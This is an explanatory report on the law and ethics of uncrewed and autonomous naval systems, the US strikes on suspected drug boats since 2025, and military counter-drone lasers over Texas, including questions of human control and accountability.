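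Ukraine has used explosive boats for much longer, and its usual method is better known. Operators steer by satellite link, watch video from the boat and choose the ship to hit. These attacks forced Russia to move much of its fleet away from occupied Crimea, and Ukraine later put heat-seeking missiles on some boats to shoot at aircraft, as The Aviationist notes. The main weakness of this method is that operators lose control of the boat if the link fails. In September 2022, Ukrainian boats heading for Sevastopol reportedly lost contact because the Starlink satellite service did not cover the waters around Crimea, and washed ashore without exploding. Newer Ukrainian boats reportedly have some automatic targeting, which would make them less dependent on the link but also take part of the decision away from the operator.

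Centcom wants more such weapons. In December 2025 it created Task Force Scorpion Strike, a squadron for one-way attack drones, which explode when they hit the target. In August 2026 it announced plans for Task Force Falcon Strike, a multinational force that would use such drones in the air, on the surface and under water. Military Times reports the plan without naming the partners or explaining which country's commander would approve an attack. If one country supplied the tracking data, another approved the target and a third provided the boat, each government could blame the others for a mistake unless records showed what each had done.

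Joshua Tallis of the Center for Naval Analyses, an American research organisation, told Military Times that uncrewed craft remain best suited to surveillance and that there is too little evidence so far to say their use for strikes has really changed.

### Delegated Autonomy Levels

When an uncrewed vessel loses its link, its operators cannot approve its actions, so it can only follow instructions that someone gave it earlier, including any instruction to fire, hold fire or return to base.

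The Navy plans to use a scale called Delegated Autonomy Levels, which Admiral Daryl Caudle, the chief of naval operations, set out in his Fighting Instructions of February 2026. The levels will define "what a unit manned or unmanned can do independently", as Military Times quotes him. A unit's level depends partly on how well it can sense the battle around it, work out what matters and act without waiting for headquarters.

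Navies have long delegated like this to people. A captain in 1800 carried written orders because a reply from London could take months. But he could recognise when the orders no longer fitted the situation, because a war had ended or an enemy ship was trying to surrender. An uncrewed boat detects only what its designers prepared it to detect, so the same level could mean different things for a destroyer and a Corsair.

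Technical ability is also not enough to decide how much freedom a boat should have. A boat might detect and hit other vessels very reliably but be unable to recognise a surrender. A sensible scale would rate each task separately, so that a boat could have wide freedom to navigate and none to fire. Military Times does not list the levels of the Navy's scale, and it is unclear whether the scale works this way.

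An uncrewed boat can also lose its operator if the ship controlling it sinks. Another ship could take over only if it had the right codes, a link and an up-to-date copy of the boat's orders. In October 2026 the Navy announced that the USS Theodore Roosevelt's carrier group had deployed with an uncrewed vessel but did not disclose its type or payload, according to Shephard's *Who commands the uncrewed systems when the mothership goes down?*. In February Caudle wanted specialist commanders for groups of uncrewed craft, but the Navy had been discussing the idea for only two weeks, Military Times reported.

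The Navy has since opened a centre in Virginia whose work includes testing uncrewed craft when communications are degraded or denied, according to *Navy creates warfighting development center in Virginia* (Harper, 2026). The Pentagon also plans an Autonomous Warfare Command.

### Whether limits set in advance are a form of control

Albrecht, Braun and colleagues argue in *The Limits of Meaningful Human Control of AI in the Maritime Domain* that meaningful human control is unworkable for some vessels. They say it requires a competent person to take part in every ethically serious decision, because only then can that person fairly bear responsibility for the result. A commander who decides only when and how to use a system, and leaves later decisions to software, does not meet this standard.

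At sea, physical limits often make the standard impossible to meet. Links to ships carry little data, and seawater absorbs radio waves so strongly that submerged craft have to communicate by cable or sound. A cable limits the craft's range. Sound travels through seawater at about 1,500 metres a second, so a message to a craft 30 kilometres away takes 20 seconds and the reply takes another 20. At 5,000 bits a second, a plausible rate for an acoustic link, a 100-kilobyte picture would take another 160 seconds to send.

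The second difficulty would remain even with better radios. Navies automate decisions partly to make them faster, and requiring a person to approve each one either loses some of that speed or makes the approval a formality.

Albrecht and colleagues argue that if responsibility for killing is non-negotiable, and only close human control can preserve it, then nobody should use a fully autonomous weapon. Their argument therefore doesn't permit a navy to give up human control of weapons where it is inconvenient. They accept looser oversight for tasks with less at stake.

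A commander can exercise control over an uncrewed vessel beforehand by limiting where it may operate, for how long and against what. The ICRC has recommended such limits for autonomous weapons, but alongside human supervision. The 1907 Hague convention on naval mines relies on limits alone. Because nobody could send an order to a drifting mine, it requires unanchored contact mines to be built to become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them loses control of them. It also requires torpedoes to become harmless if they miss.

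Suppose an armed, uncrewed patrol boat is guarding an anchorage near busy fishing grounds when jamming cuts its link. For the next four hours, its orders allow it to fire on any small boat that enters a set area and heads for the anchorage at more than 25 knots. On average, two fast civilian boats enter the area each hour, and one in 20 of them fits the rule. The patrol boat would then attack an average of two civilian boats in every five jammed patrols.

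Ending the vessel's authority to fire 15 minutes after the link fails would reduce the expected toll to one civilian boat attacked in 40 patrols. Moving the vessel to a closed area, which a fast civilian boat enters only once every 20 hours, would reduce it to one in 100, even if the vessel could still fire for the full four hours. The numbers are invented, but they show that an officer who sets the limits can prevent most of the deaths, so it seems wrong to say the officer has no control.

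The limits do not protect a family whose speedboat fits the rule, whereas a person watching the camera feed might see children on deck. Albrecht and colleagues are right on this point, because the officer has controlled the risk without judging the boat that the weapon hits.

Jamming also makes geographic limits unreliable. An enemy who jams the command link may interfere with satellite navigation too, and a vessel that cannot determine its position cannot detect when it has left the permitted area. A time limit is more reliable because the vessel carries its own clock.

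For this patrol boat, the best standing order is probably to stop firing when the link fails, keep recording and withdraw until the link returns. An enemy could then stop it from firing by jamming the link, which is a real drawback, but the boat has no crew who could die because it held its fire. If the boat were the only protection for a crewed tanker, the commander would face a harder choice, and might allow it to fire on incoming missiles but not on boats that could have people aboard.

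In Saronic's own tests, eight Corsairs sailed a combined total of more than 4,500 nautical miles over several days, partly without communications, according to gCaptain. The tests covered navigation, which is much easier to do without a communications link than assessing a contact is.

The same order would make an armed, uncrewed submarine nearly useless, because it may be out of contact for most of its mission. But a rule allowing attacks only on submerged targets would protect nearly all civilians, since few travel under water. It would not protect neutral submarines. A navy can agree with its allies on where each will operate, but neutral navies rarely disclose where their submarines are.

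### Killing people to protect a craft with nobody aboard

Other states can also capture a craft that has no crew to defend it. In December 2016 Chinese sailors lifted an American underwater glider, a slow instrument for measuring the ocean, out of the South China Sea while its mother ship was preparing to recover it. The United States called the glider a "sovereign immune vessel" and demanded its return (Fletcher, Lesse and colleagues, 2025, *Uncrewed and Autonomous Systems*). China gave it back within a week.

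In August 2022 an Iranian Revolutionary Guard ship took a Saildrone, an uncrewed American surface vessel, in tow in the Gulf. An American patrol ship and a helicopter responded, and the Iranians released it after about four hours. Days later an Iranian warship hauled two more Saildrones aboard in the Red Sea and returned them the next day. Iran claimed to have been removing a hazard to shipping, as China had when it seized an American underwater drone in the South China Sea in 2016. Nobody fired a shot in any of these incidents, and the United States recovered all four craft.

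In June 2019, Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone near the Strait of Hormuz. The two governments disagreed about whether the drone had been in Iranian airspace. Trump planned strikes in return but called them off. He said he had learned that about 150 people would die, which was "not proportionate to shooting down an unmanned drone".

The United States responded differently in 2026. In September Iran said it had captured a Dive-LD, an underwater vehicle made by Anduril, that had malfunctioned during a survey. Centcom said the vehicle was an older model that did not collect sensitive data. Centcom has since said that two Iranian boats tried to take a Saildrone in the Strait of Hormuz and that American forces destroyed both boats. The Military Times account does not mention casualties or a warning.

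Whether American forces could lawfully do this depends first on whether an armed conflict was under way. A ceasefire had begun on 8 April, but Trump declared it over in July, and strikes followed. If the conflict was continuing, Iranian naval boats were military objectives that American forces could attack whether or not a Saildrone was nearby. Under the same law, Iran could capture the Saildrone as enemy military equipment. If the boats belonged to fishermen whom the Guard had sent to fetch the Saildrone, the Americans would have needed evidence that the men were taking a direct part in the fighting before attacking them.

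In peacetime, killing people to protect or recover a Saildrone is hard to justify. When human rights law governs the encounter, officers may use lethal force only to protect life, and a Saildrone has no crew. A government might claim national self-defence instead. In a 2003 case between Iran and the United States over attacks on oil platforms, the International Court of Justice did not exclude that the mining of a single military vessel could justify self-defence. But that vessel had a crew, and any response must be necessary and proportionate. In 2022 four hours of waiting and watching got a Saildrone back, so it would be hard to argue that shooting was necessary.

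Some captures would put lives at risk. Whoever seizes a Corsair full of explosives has a weapon, and a surveillance boat may be a convoy's only warning of an attack. In such cases, a commander could justify force as a way to protect people. The price of the craft is not enough to justify it, and a navy that buys boats because it can afford to lose them will have trouble arguing that it must kill to keep one. Tallis put the price of a Corsair at about $1.1 million, citing open estimates, and told Military Times that nobody has settled how much risk the military should accept with such craft.

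Secret data is a better reason than money to defend an uncrewed boat from capture, but engineers can reduce the risk of exposure by having the boat erase its memory when someone opens the hull. They should also be wary of programming an armed boat to defend itself, because it would be killing people to protect equipment, whereas a sailor who fires on boarders may be saving a shipmate.

### Whether an uncrewed vessel can be a warship

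The American claim of immunity rests partly on treating these craft as ships. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea does not define "ship". Fletcher and colleagues found that the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand all treat uncrewed craft as ships or vessels in at least some circumstances. Britain registered 23 uncrewed craft in 2021. The researchers do not think this practice is enough to establish a worldwide rule.

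Under Article 29 of the convention, a warship must also belong to a state's armed forces, carry marks of its nationality, be commanded by a commissioned officer and have a crew under military discipline. The US Navy's legal handbook accepts a crew that mans the vessel "by remote or other means" as meeting the last condition. That reading is possible because the article does not explicitly require the crew to be aboard. A critic could answer that the drafters had no need to specify this in 1982, when warships had people on them. The United States has not ratified the convention but treats many of its rules as binding custom.

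A boat operated by a company's employees would fail even the American test, because contractors are not under military discipline. The June Corsair is more likely to pass, since Centcom described it as a Navy vessel operated by Task Force 59, but that description does not establish whether everyone at the controls was in uniform.

In peacetime, failing the test may make little difference, because ships that a state owns or operates only for non-commercial government service also have immunity. Foreign authorities may not arrest, search or inspect them. The handbook claims the same protection for every uncrewed system the Navy owns, whether or not it is a ship. Immunity is more doubtful for a craft that a contractor both owns and operates.

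Immune vessels still face limits on where they can operate. According to Fletcher and colleagues, collecting intelligence in another state's territorial sea is inconsistent with innocent passage, the right to sail through peacefully. The coastal state can order an offending warship to leave but may not seize it. At its narrowest, the Strait of Hormuz lies entirely within Iranian and Omani waters. Ships may pass through it without stopping, but that right may not cover a Saildrone that lingers to watch the traffic.

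A vessel's legal status matters more in war, because by tradition only warships may carry out attacks at sea. A one-way Corsair can arguably count as a weapon, like a torpedo, and the law then concerns the forces that launched it. That argument is harder to make for a reusable boat with guns. Shephard reported that the acting Navy secretary, Hung Cao, invited listeners to "imagine having more guns out there" when he announced the vessel with the Theodore Roosevelt.

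### Rescue, and the master of a ship with nobody aboard

Article 98 of the convention requires states to make the masters of their ships help people in distress, as far as they can without serious danger to their own ship or anyone aboard. The United States holds that this duty still applies when a ship has no crew. However, Fletcher and colleagues found no clear international ruling that a remote operator counts as the master. Some states argue that the duty is flexible and that an uncrewed craft cannot perform it.

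The June rescue weakens that argument for boats as large as a Corsair. But both soldiers were apparently able to get aboard, and an unconscious person might not be. British industry guidance sets a lower standard, under which operators do their best to inform the rescue services.

The duty also covers enemies. When American forces destroyed the two Iranian boats, the Saildrone may have been the nearest craft to any survivors. It could not have pulled them from the water, but its cameras could have shown rescuers where they were.

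The International Maritime Organization, the UN agency for shipping, has dealt with the missing master more directly in its code for autonomous merchant ships. It planned to adopt a voluntary version in May 2026 and a mandatory one that would take effect in 2032. While drafting the code, its committees agreed that every such ship must have a human master, however autonomous it is. The master may work ashore but must have the means to intervene when necessary. Several people may serve as master during a voyage, but only one at a time. The drafts also call for defined conditions in which the ship may operate by itself, and a safe fallback, such as stopping, when those conditions no longer hold.

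The code does not apply to warships, but a navy could adopt the same rule. It would record one officer as the commander of each boat for every hour of a mission, including hours without a communications link, and that officer would be accountable for the boat's orders during that time.

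## US strikes on suspected drug boats since 2025

In January 2025 the US Fourth Fleet, the Navy's command for the Caribbean and the waters around Central and South America, announced Operation Southern Spear, which would use uncrewed boats and aircraft to watch smuggling routes. By the end of that year, the name also covered a campaign of air strikes on suspected drug boats. Senior officials ordered those strikes themselves, so the campaign is a test case for whether a human decision is enough to make an attack lawful.

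### How a surveillance operation gave its name to air strikes

In *Operation Southern Spear* (2025), U.S. 4th Fleet said it planned to send small robotic interceptor boats, vertical-takeoff drones and robotic vessels that can stay at sea for long periods. They would support "the detection and monitoring of illicit trafficking" by working with Coast Guard cutters and Joint Interagency Task Force South, which coordinates American surveillance of drug routes. Breaking Defense reported that the manufacturer Saildrone would supply 20 uncrewed vessels, twice as many as it had sent for an earlier operation.

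On 2 September 2025, American forces attacked a speedboat from Venezuela and killed 11 people. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth first called such strikes Southern Spear on 13 November, according to *Killing Spree* (Isacson and Walsh, 2026), a report for the Washington Office on Latin America, a human rights group that opposes the campaign. Isacson and Walsh write that the Defense Department coined the name that month, but the Fourth Fleet had been using it since January. The operation's mission statement is secret.

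The strikes had killed at least 246 people by 30 November 2026, according to CBS News' *U.S. military blows up alleged drug-smuggling boat in Caribbean Sea*. The number of strikes is less certain, partly because some people count boats and others count attacks. Head Topics' *U.S. military strike on alleged drug boat in Caribbean kills six* cites an Associated Press tally of more than 70 strikes by late October. By 14 July, Isacson and Walsh had counted 67 boats in 63 attacks. They also counted 221 dead, including people who survived the attacks but were never found.

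### The same boat, boarded or bombed

In February 2026, American forces attacked a boat with three outboard engines and visible packages, according to The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Southern Command Carries Out Lethal Strike on Suspected Drug Boat* (2026).

Before September 2025, the Coast Guard would send a cutter after a suspected drug boat and order it to stop. If the boat fled, a marksman in a helicopter could fire warning shots and then shoot out the engines. A team would board, search for drugs and arrest the crew if it found any. The Coast Guard still does this, but other American forces now use similar surveillance to prepare strikes.

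| Step | Coast Guard interception | Lethal strike |
|---|---|---|
| Detection and tracking | Aircraft, ships or uncrewed vessels find and follow the boat | The same |
| Classification | Staff recognise a speedboat | The same |
| Identification | Staff need grounds to stop the boat, and the boarding team then checks who and what is aboard | Staff conclude from intelligence that the boat is trafficking drugs for a group the government has listed as terrorist |
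| Decision | An officer orders the boat to stop | A commander orders an attack |
| Result | The crew is in custody and officers can test the cargo | The crew is dead or in the water, and much of the evidence has sunk |
| If the suspicion was wrong | The crew goes free | Nobody can undo the mistake |

Boarding a boat is therefore also a way to check whether it was identified correctly. Senator Rand Paul, a Republican critic of the strikes, has said that about a quarter of the boats the Coast Guard boards carry no drugs. If the same share applied to the 67 boats struck by mid-July, about 17 of them carried no drugs. The true share could be lower, since Southern Command (Southcom), which runs the campaign, may require better intelligence for a strike than for a boarding. Southcom has not published figures that would allow the share to be calculated.

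*Navy's unmanned vessels key to $81 million cocaine seizure in Caribbean* (Williams, 2026) reports that an uncrewed vessel found and tracked a boat designated by the interagency task force, which a Navy ship then stopped for a boarding on 16 October 2025. Williams, a naval officer, writes that the uncrewed vessel "detected and identified" the target, but the admiral he quotes credits the watch-floor team with identifying it. If the admiral is right, people interpreted the track that the uncrewed vessel supplied.

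That same day, an American strike on a semi-submersible craft in the Caribbean killed two of the four men aboard. The Navy picked up the other two and sent them home. Isacson and Walsh report that none of the three survivors rescued by July faced charges in their own countries. This is hard to reconcile with the US government's account of the crews, because it could have tried to detain the men as enemy fighters or prosecute them as smugglers instead of releasing them.

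*U.S. Southern Command Destroys 70th Suspected Drug Boat* (The Maritime Executive, 2026) describes operations as lethal when aircraft act alone and non-lethal when Coast Guard or Marine boarding teams take part. In September 2026, Marines boarded two boats that supplied fuel to smugglers, handed the crews to Ecuador and blew up the empty boats. Southern Command can therefore stop some boats without killing anyone, at least when a boarding team is within reach.

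### What is known about AI in finding the boats

Software may have helped find some of the boats, but no public evidence connects it to a particular strike. *Why won’t the Pentagon say if it’s using AI*, a newsletter article by theiceman, gives the most detailed account. Palantir lists Southcom among the users of Maven, the software that also handled targets in Iran. Cameron Stanley, now the Pentagon's AI chief, has said Southcom once used Maven to identify a drug boat that officers then boarded. An official at the agency that manages Maven told the journalist Katrina Manson that the software had helped in the "detection, classification, and ultimate interdiction" of more than three dozen suspicious vessels.

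When a newsletter asked whether AI had played a role in the US strikes on suspected drug boats, a US Southern Command spokesperson declined to say. A person familiar with the operations said Special Operations Command was adamant that it had not used the AI system Maven for the strikes.

In March 2026 Senator Kirsten Gillibrand asked Southcom's commander, General Francis Donovan, to promise not to use AI in a decision to kill. According to theiceman, he said of the previous night's targeting, "There were only humans involved. The data was helping us make decisions." His answer rules out an automatic decision that night, but software could still have picked out the boat or ranked it above others before the people met.

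Jesselyn Radack, a lawyer for whistleblowers, told the newsletter that the speed and tempo of the strikes suggest the use of AI. The tempo is weak evidence, because 63 attacks in the 315 days to mid-July is one every five days, a rate analysts could manage without Maven. Her stronger argument is that the Pentagon developed Maven for tasks like finding small boats across a huge area of sea.

Southcom plans to use more automation. In April 2026 it announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which will use autonomous, semi-autonomous and uncrewed systems against cartels and for other tasks, according to the U.S. Department of War's *Southcom Establishes Autonomous Warfare Command*. The military had carried out more than 50 strikes by then, according to Just Security's *Timeline of Boat Strikes and Related Actions*, so officials did not choose those boats through this command.

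The official announcements name who gave the orders. Isacson and Walsh attribute 30 of the first 63 attacks to Donovan, 19 to President Trump and 14 to Hegseth. The public evidence suggests that a person was in the loop each time and had the authority to refuse, so a ban on fully autonomous weapons would probably have made no difference, as at Minab. A person's approval makes it easier to find out who is responsible, but it does not make the killing lawful if the officials had no legal right to kill the crews.

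A rule such as "a speedboat on a known smuggling route with a suspected link to a listed group" is simple enough to put into software. If the rule is unlawful when officers apply it, software would apply the same unlawful rule to more boats.

### Whether there is an armed conflict with the cartels

The administration has told Congress that the United States is in a "non-international armed conflict" with drug cartels and that the boat crews are "unlawful combatants", according to CBS News' *U.S. forces strike alleged drug boat in Pacific, second since Maduro's capture*. A non-international armed conflict is one between a state and an organised armed group, or between such groups. The claim matters because in war a state may kill enemy fighters without first trying to arrest them.

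The Justice Department set out its reasoning in a still-secret memo dated 5 September 2025, three days after the first strike. In it, the department cites fentanyl's potential as a chemical weapon, according to Executive Functions' *Boat Strikes + Drug-related Military Ops*. Press reports say the department also treats the drugs as lawful targets because drug money pays for the cartels' violence. The administration also claims self-defence.

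The usual legal test for this kind of conflict is based on how intense the fighting is between the parties and how organised the armed group is. Some cartels are well organised and heavily armed, and drugs kill tens of thousands of Americans a year, but selling drugs can cause enormous harm without being an armed attack. The fentanyl argument is also weak because smugglers usually bring fentanyl overland from Mexico, according to Associated Press' *Strikes on 3 more alleged drug boats kill 11 people* (2026). The main drug leaving South America is cocaine.

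Listing a cartel as a terrorist organisation lets the government freeze assets and refuse visas, but it cannot make people lawful military targets when there is no armed conflict, as Human Rights Watch (2025) explains. In that case, human rights law permits killing only to protect life. The UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, said in a statement quoted by Common Dreams that none of the people on the boats "appeared to pose an imminent threat to the lives of others".

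Ben Saul, a UN special rapporteur, said in September 2026 that the attacks were unlawful and plausibly amount to crimes against humanity, according to Freedom Bunker's *Boat Strikes Are Back* (2026). Crimes against humanity can occur in peacetime, but war crimes require an armed conflict, so critics who deny that one exists weaken their case when they call the strikes war crimes. Isacson and Walsh avoid this problem by calling the strikes murder under American law and extrajudicial executions under international law.

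The law blog Just Security has collected much of the legal analysis. In one article there, Schmitt, Goodman and Bridgeman argue that the crews, drugs and boats are not lawful targets. Even in an armed conflict, the principle of distinction would apply to each boat and everyone aboard. Southcom told the Pentagon's inspector general that it can target a listed group's "members, affiliates, and vessels". "Affiliate" could cover a fisherman who agreed to carry one load for money. Isacson and Walsh say officials reportedly do not know the identities of many of the people they kill.

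Allied governments that shared radar tracks of speedboats with the United States could once expect them to lead to arrests, but the tracks can now lead to strikes. Canada, Britain, France and the Netherlands have taken steps to avoid sharing intelligence that could enable a strike, according to Isacson and Walsh, while El Salvador, the Dominican Republic and Trinidad and Tobago appear to have given logistical support. A country could share data on condition that it leads only to boardings, but would have difficulty checking whether the United States complied.

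### The second strike on 2 September 2025

The first strike of the campaign left two men alive on the capsized wreck. Admiral Frank Bradley, then head of Joint Special Operations Command, ordered another strike, which killed them. Three people familiar with his briefings to Congress told The Intercept (2026) that the men had drifted for roughly 45 minutes. One of the three said the military had a clear view of the men for at least 35 minutes, with no time pressure and no other vessels nearby.

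Under the law of armed conflict, people are shipwrecked if they are in danger at sea and refrain from hostile acts. The ban on attacking them and the duty to search for them also apply in a conflict with an armed group, so both bind the US government even under its own theory that it is in such a conflict. The Pentagon's law of war manual cites an order to fire on the shipwrecked as an example of a clearly illegal order. In 1921 a German court convicted two submarine officers over an attack on lifeboats from the hospital ship Llandovery Castle and rejected the defense that they had followed orders.

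The Defense Department and several Republicans in Congress say the two men may still have been "in the fight". A source told CBS News that the men were trying to climb back onto the boat. A shipwrecked man who aims a rifle loses his protection, but someone might also climb onto wreckage to avoid drowning. If the concern was that another boat might come for the men or the drugs, American forces could have watched for it and stopped it. If there was no armed conflict, the justification is weaker still, because killing the men would have been justified only if they posed an imminent threat to someone's life.

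Unlike the crews in the air-defence shootdowns, Bradley had plenty of time and could see the survivors, so time pressure and poor information do not explain the decision to fire again. Better displays or a slower approval process would have made little difference if the people giving the order believed they were entitled to kill the survivors.

Officials also confirmed to CBS News that the United States used an aircraft painted like a civilian plane in the September attack. If the attack was part of an armed conflict, pretending to be civilian to kill an enemy can be perfidy, which the law of war forbids. If it was a police matter, the boat's crew apparently had little chance to recognise the plane as a government aircraft and surrender.

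In later cases Southcom has usually said that it immediately notified the Coast Guard about survivors. By mid-July 2026, 28 people had reportedly survived the first explosion of an attack. Rescuers recovered three of them, a follow-up strike killed two, and the other 23 were never recovered. After a strike on 30 December 2025, eight people jumped overboard, and a Coast Guard plane did not set out for the area until almost two days later. Notifying the Coast Guard is a poor substitute for rescue, because the command chooses the time and place of an attack and could send a ship there beforehand.

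### Congress, courts and military investigators

Congress has neither authorised nor stopped the campaign. In October 2025 the Senate rejected a resolution to end the strikes by 51 votes to 48. Two attempts in January 2026 to limit military action in Venezuela, which did not directly address the boat strikes, failed on tied votes, with Vice President J.D. Vance breaking the Senate's tie and the House splitting 215 to 215, according to Just Security.

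The War Powers Resolution generally requires a president to end "hostilities" after 60 days unless Congress approves them. The administration says the strikes are part of an armed conflict but are not hostilities under that law. Officials have argued that the boat crews cannot endanger Americans who attack them from a distance, largely with drones. By this reasoning, a president could fight for years without congressional approval as long as uncrewed weapons kept American personnel out of danger.

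Relatives of two Trinidadian men killed on 14 October 2025 sued the US government for wrongful death in Massachusetts in January 2026, according to Freedom Bunker. In November, Ecuadorian fishermen filed the first lawsuit by survivors, in Pittsburgh. They allege that two armed drones from an American vessel hit their boat in March, and two of the 17 crew suffered severe burns. Ecuador's navy had reportedly inspected the boat hours earlier and found no contraband.

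In a wrongful-death suit over a strike, a court usually has to decide whether the government has consented to be sued before it can examine the attack. The government may also refuse to hand over secret evidence. A suit can win money for the family and force some facts to be made public, but it cannot lead to a prison sentence.

In December 2025, the family of Alejandro Carranza, a Colombian they describe as a fisherman, petitioned the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights over his death in a strike. The commission can investigate, publish findings and recommend compensation, but it cannot compel the United States to pay or punish anyone. The United States has not accepted the jurisdiction of the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, so the commission cannot take the case there.

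The Pentagon's new inspector general reportedly put a review of the strikes on hold in March 2026, but announced one in May. It will examine whether the military followed its established targeting framework, according to *Pentagon watchdog to evaluate U.S. military's boat strikes in Latin America* (Finley, 2026). The review could reveal missing checks or poor intelligence. But staff can follow every step of a targeting process and still target someone they have no right to kill, and a review limited to the process would not settle whether that happened.

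The International Bar Association's *US presidency* reports that the government denies anyone gave illegal orders on 2 September. The military has announced no court-martial over the strikes. Isacson and Walsh think the Justice Department's memo makes it harder to hold uniformed personnel responsible, because it gave the orders an appearance of legality. That argument is strongest for a drone crew whose superiors assured them the strikes were legal, and much weaker for the officials who asked for the assurance or for anyone who fired on shipwrecked people.

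### Evidence a surveillance system would have to keep

Southcom announced a strike on 26 May 2026 through DVIDS, the military's media service, and said that intelligence had confirmed drug trafficking on a known route. It called the man killed a "narco-terrorist" but did not name him or his group, or describe the cargo. To check these claims, outsiders have only the announcement and a short video of the explosion.

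Investigators reviewing the identification would need the full track from the first detection, the time and position of each observation, and the unedited video. As in the Minab case, they would also need the source and date of every claim about the target, and any evidence that the target was not linked to a listed group. If staff linked only the boat's owner to a cartel, they should record that in the file, because the owner may not have been aboard.

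Evidence about cargo needs similar care, because packages on deck may contain cocaine, fuel or food. The file should include the clearest images taken before the attack and any informant's report about the loading. After a strike, a ship searching for survivors could also collect floating packages for testing. A large explosion is weak evidence about the cargo, because the missile or the boat's fuel could have caused it.

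If software was involved, the system should save its version number, the label it gave the boat, its confidence in that label, the image it used and the other boats it flagged. Investigators would also need the names of the people who approved the strike, the legal authority they relied on, and the position of the nearest ship that could have boarded the boat.

The Ecuadorian case shows why the whole track matters. If American sensors followed the boat all day, the recording could show the navy's inspection and whether the boat met anyone afterwards. If they first detected it minutes before the attack, staff might never have known about the inspection. Either recording would help a judge more than a general statement that intelligence had confirmed trafficking.

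Southcom could protect its informants and surveillance methods by giving the complete files only to the inspector general, the congressional committees and a judge who can read them in private. In April 2026, it told the inspector general that it could not provide an account of all its strikes and interceptions for public release.

Investigators could also test the intelligence without evidence from the sunken boats. They could apply Southcom's strike criteria to boats that the Coast Guard boarded and count how many of those that met the criteria carried drugs. If 100 boats met the criteria and 20 of them carried no drugs, the error rate for the cargo would be 20 percent, although finding drugs would still not establish a right to kill the crew.

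## Shooting down drones over home territory

Smugglers on the Mexican border also fly small drones, and American forces now shoot at the drones with lasers. Nobody is aboard a drone, so a mistaken shot is less likely to kill someone than a strike on a boat. But airliners, medical helicopters and other agencies' drones use the same airspace. In February 2026, two laser firings near El Paso, Texas, led the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the civil aviation regulator, to close airspace.

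### How a counter-drone system works

Most systems start with radar. A radar's detection range grows only with the fourth root of an object's radar cross-section, a measure of how strongly the object reflects radar waves. A radar that detects a light aircraft with a cross-section of one square metre at 20 kilometres would detect a small drone with a cross-section of 0.01 square metres at about 6 kilometres. At 20 metres a second, the drone would cover that distance in roughly five minutes, and hills or buildings often shorten the warning time.

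A radar sensitive enough to detect drones also picks up birds and balloons, and a foil balloon can return a stronger echo than a plastic drone. Software therefore analyzes how each object moves. Spinning rotors add a fast flutter to the echo, wings beat more slowly, and a balloon drifts with the wind.

Radio receivers can detect the link between a drone and its pilot, and often identify the model. Larger drones in the United States must also broadcast their owner and position, according to The Independent's *What to know about the counter drone technology that triggered the closure*. But a drone on a preset route may send no signal, just like a balloon. Ordinary and thermal cameras can often distinguish the two if the object is close and the air is clear.

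Software combines these readings into a track and a label, such as drone, bird, balloon or aircraft, and points the camera and the weapon. In the usual American arrangement, a commander or someone with delegated authority then decides whether the object is a threat and orders fire. If the weapon is a laser, software holds the beam on the drone after the order, because no gunner could keep it by hand on a few centimetres of a moving target for several seconds.

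| Method | Effect on the drone | Main danger to others |
|---|---|---|
| Jamming | Blocks its control or navigation signals, so it may land, turn back or drift | Can disrupt the navigation and radios of passing aircraft |
| Interceptor drone | Rams it or catches it in a net | Both craft may fall |
| Gun or missile | Breaks it up | Shots that miss come down somewhere |
| Laser | Heats a part until it fails | The beam continues past the target and can injure a pilot's eyes; wreckage falls |

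### The closure of El Paso's airspace

Late on 10 February the FAA imposed a ten-day ban on flights below 18,000 feet over El Paso, but lifted it after seven or eight hours. Medical flights had to divert to Las Cruces, about 45 miles away, according to NPR's *El Paso airspace closure due to use of U.S. military anti-drone technology* (2026).

Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy first said that the FAA and the military had dealt with a cartel drone. Unnamed officials gave a different account. One told NPR that the Pentagon had let Customs and Border Protection (CBP), part of the Department of Homeland Security, use a military laser against a suspected cartel drone, and that the target appeared to have been a foil party balloon. Skores and Cooper reported in *Transportation secretary says it was not a mistake to close airspace* (2026) that when reporters later asked Duffy about his explanation,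 he replied, "I use information that I get."

The unnamed sources also disagree about what the laser hit. Several told CBS News that it had brought down one balloon, and one official said the military's counter-drone equipment had disabled at least one cartel drone, according to *Airspace closure followed spat over drone-related tests and party balloon shoot-down*. The Associated Press reported that the laser hit nothing. In August, Northern Command, which runs the military's operations in North America, announced its first high-energy laser strike on cartel-linked drones, according to Llanos (2026) in *U.S. Military Uses New Laser Technology to Down ‘Cartel-Linked’ Drones*. If that was the first such strike, no laser had brought down a cartel drone in February, though another weapon might have.

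Official statements are clearer about who closed the airspace than about who ordered the laser fired. *Lawmakers demand answers after unprecedented FAA flight restrictions disrupt El Paso region* (Moore, 2026) reports that, according to the administration, FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford acted "without alerting White House, Pentagon, or Homeland Security officials". The New York Times, citing internal FAA emails, reported that an FAA lawyer had repeatedly warned the Pentagon and CBP of a closure unless the uncoordinated laser tests stopped. By that account, the Pentagon and CBP should have expected a closure, though they may not have known when it would happen.

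The Pentagon denies that it left the FAA uninformed. Mark Ditlevson, then deputy to its top homeland-defence official, told senators that the two agencies had shared data for more than 14 months and that the Pentagon had notified the FAA before firing, according to Roll Call's *Senators question Pentagon official over El Paso airspace closure* (2026). Senator Tim Kaine cited reports that the notice came only minutes beforehand. An airliner flying at 250 knots covers nearly 40 kilometres in five minutes, so controllers given such short notice would already have aircraft close by. *Pentagon shoots down US Customs and Border Protection drone with laser system* (Muntean, Skores and Dautrich, 2026) reports that the firing also came before a planned meeting on the laser's risks.

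### The border agency's own drone

About two weeks later, the military used a laser to shoot down a CBP drone near Fort Hancock, 50 miles southeast of El Paso. CBS News' *Pentagon shoots down Customs and Border Protection drone in Texas* dates this to Wednesday 25 February, while the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. military used laser to take down Border Protection drone, lawmakers say* (2026) dates it to Thursday. In a joint statement, the Pentagon, CBP and the FAA confirmed that the military had engaged a "seemingly threatening" drone in military airspace, far from towns and commercial aircraft. Slayton's *Military shoots down Customs and Border Protection drone with a laser* (2026) notes that the statement did not mention the drone's owner or the weapon. Members of Congress identified the drone as CBP's after officials notified them.

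This time it was apparently the soldiers who lacked information. CBP had not told the Pentagon that its drone would be in the area, according to CBS News' *Military laser misfire downs CBP drone in West Texas*.

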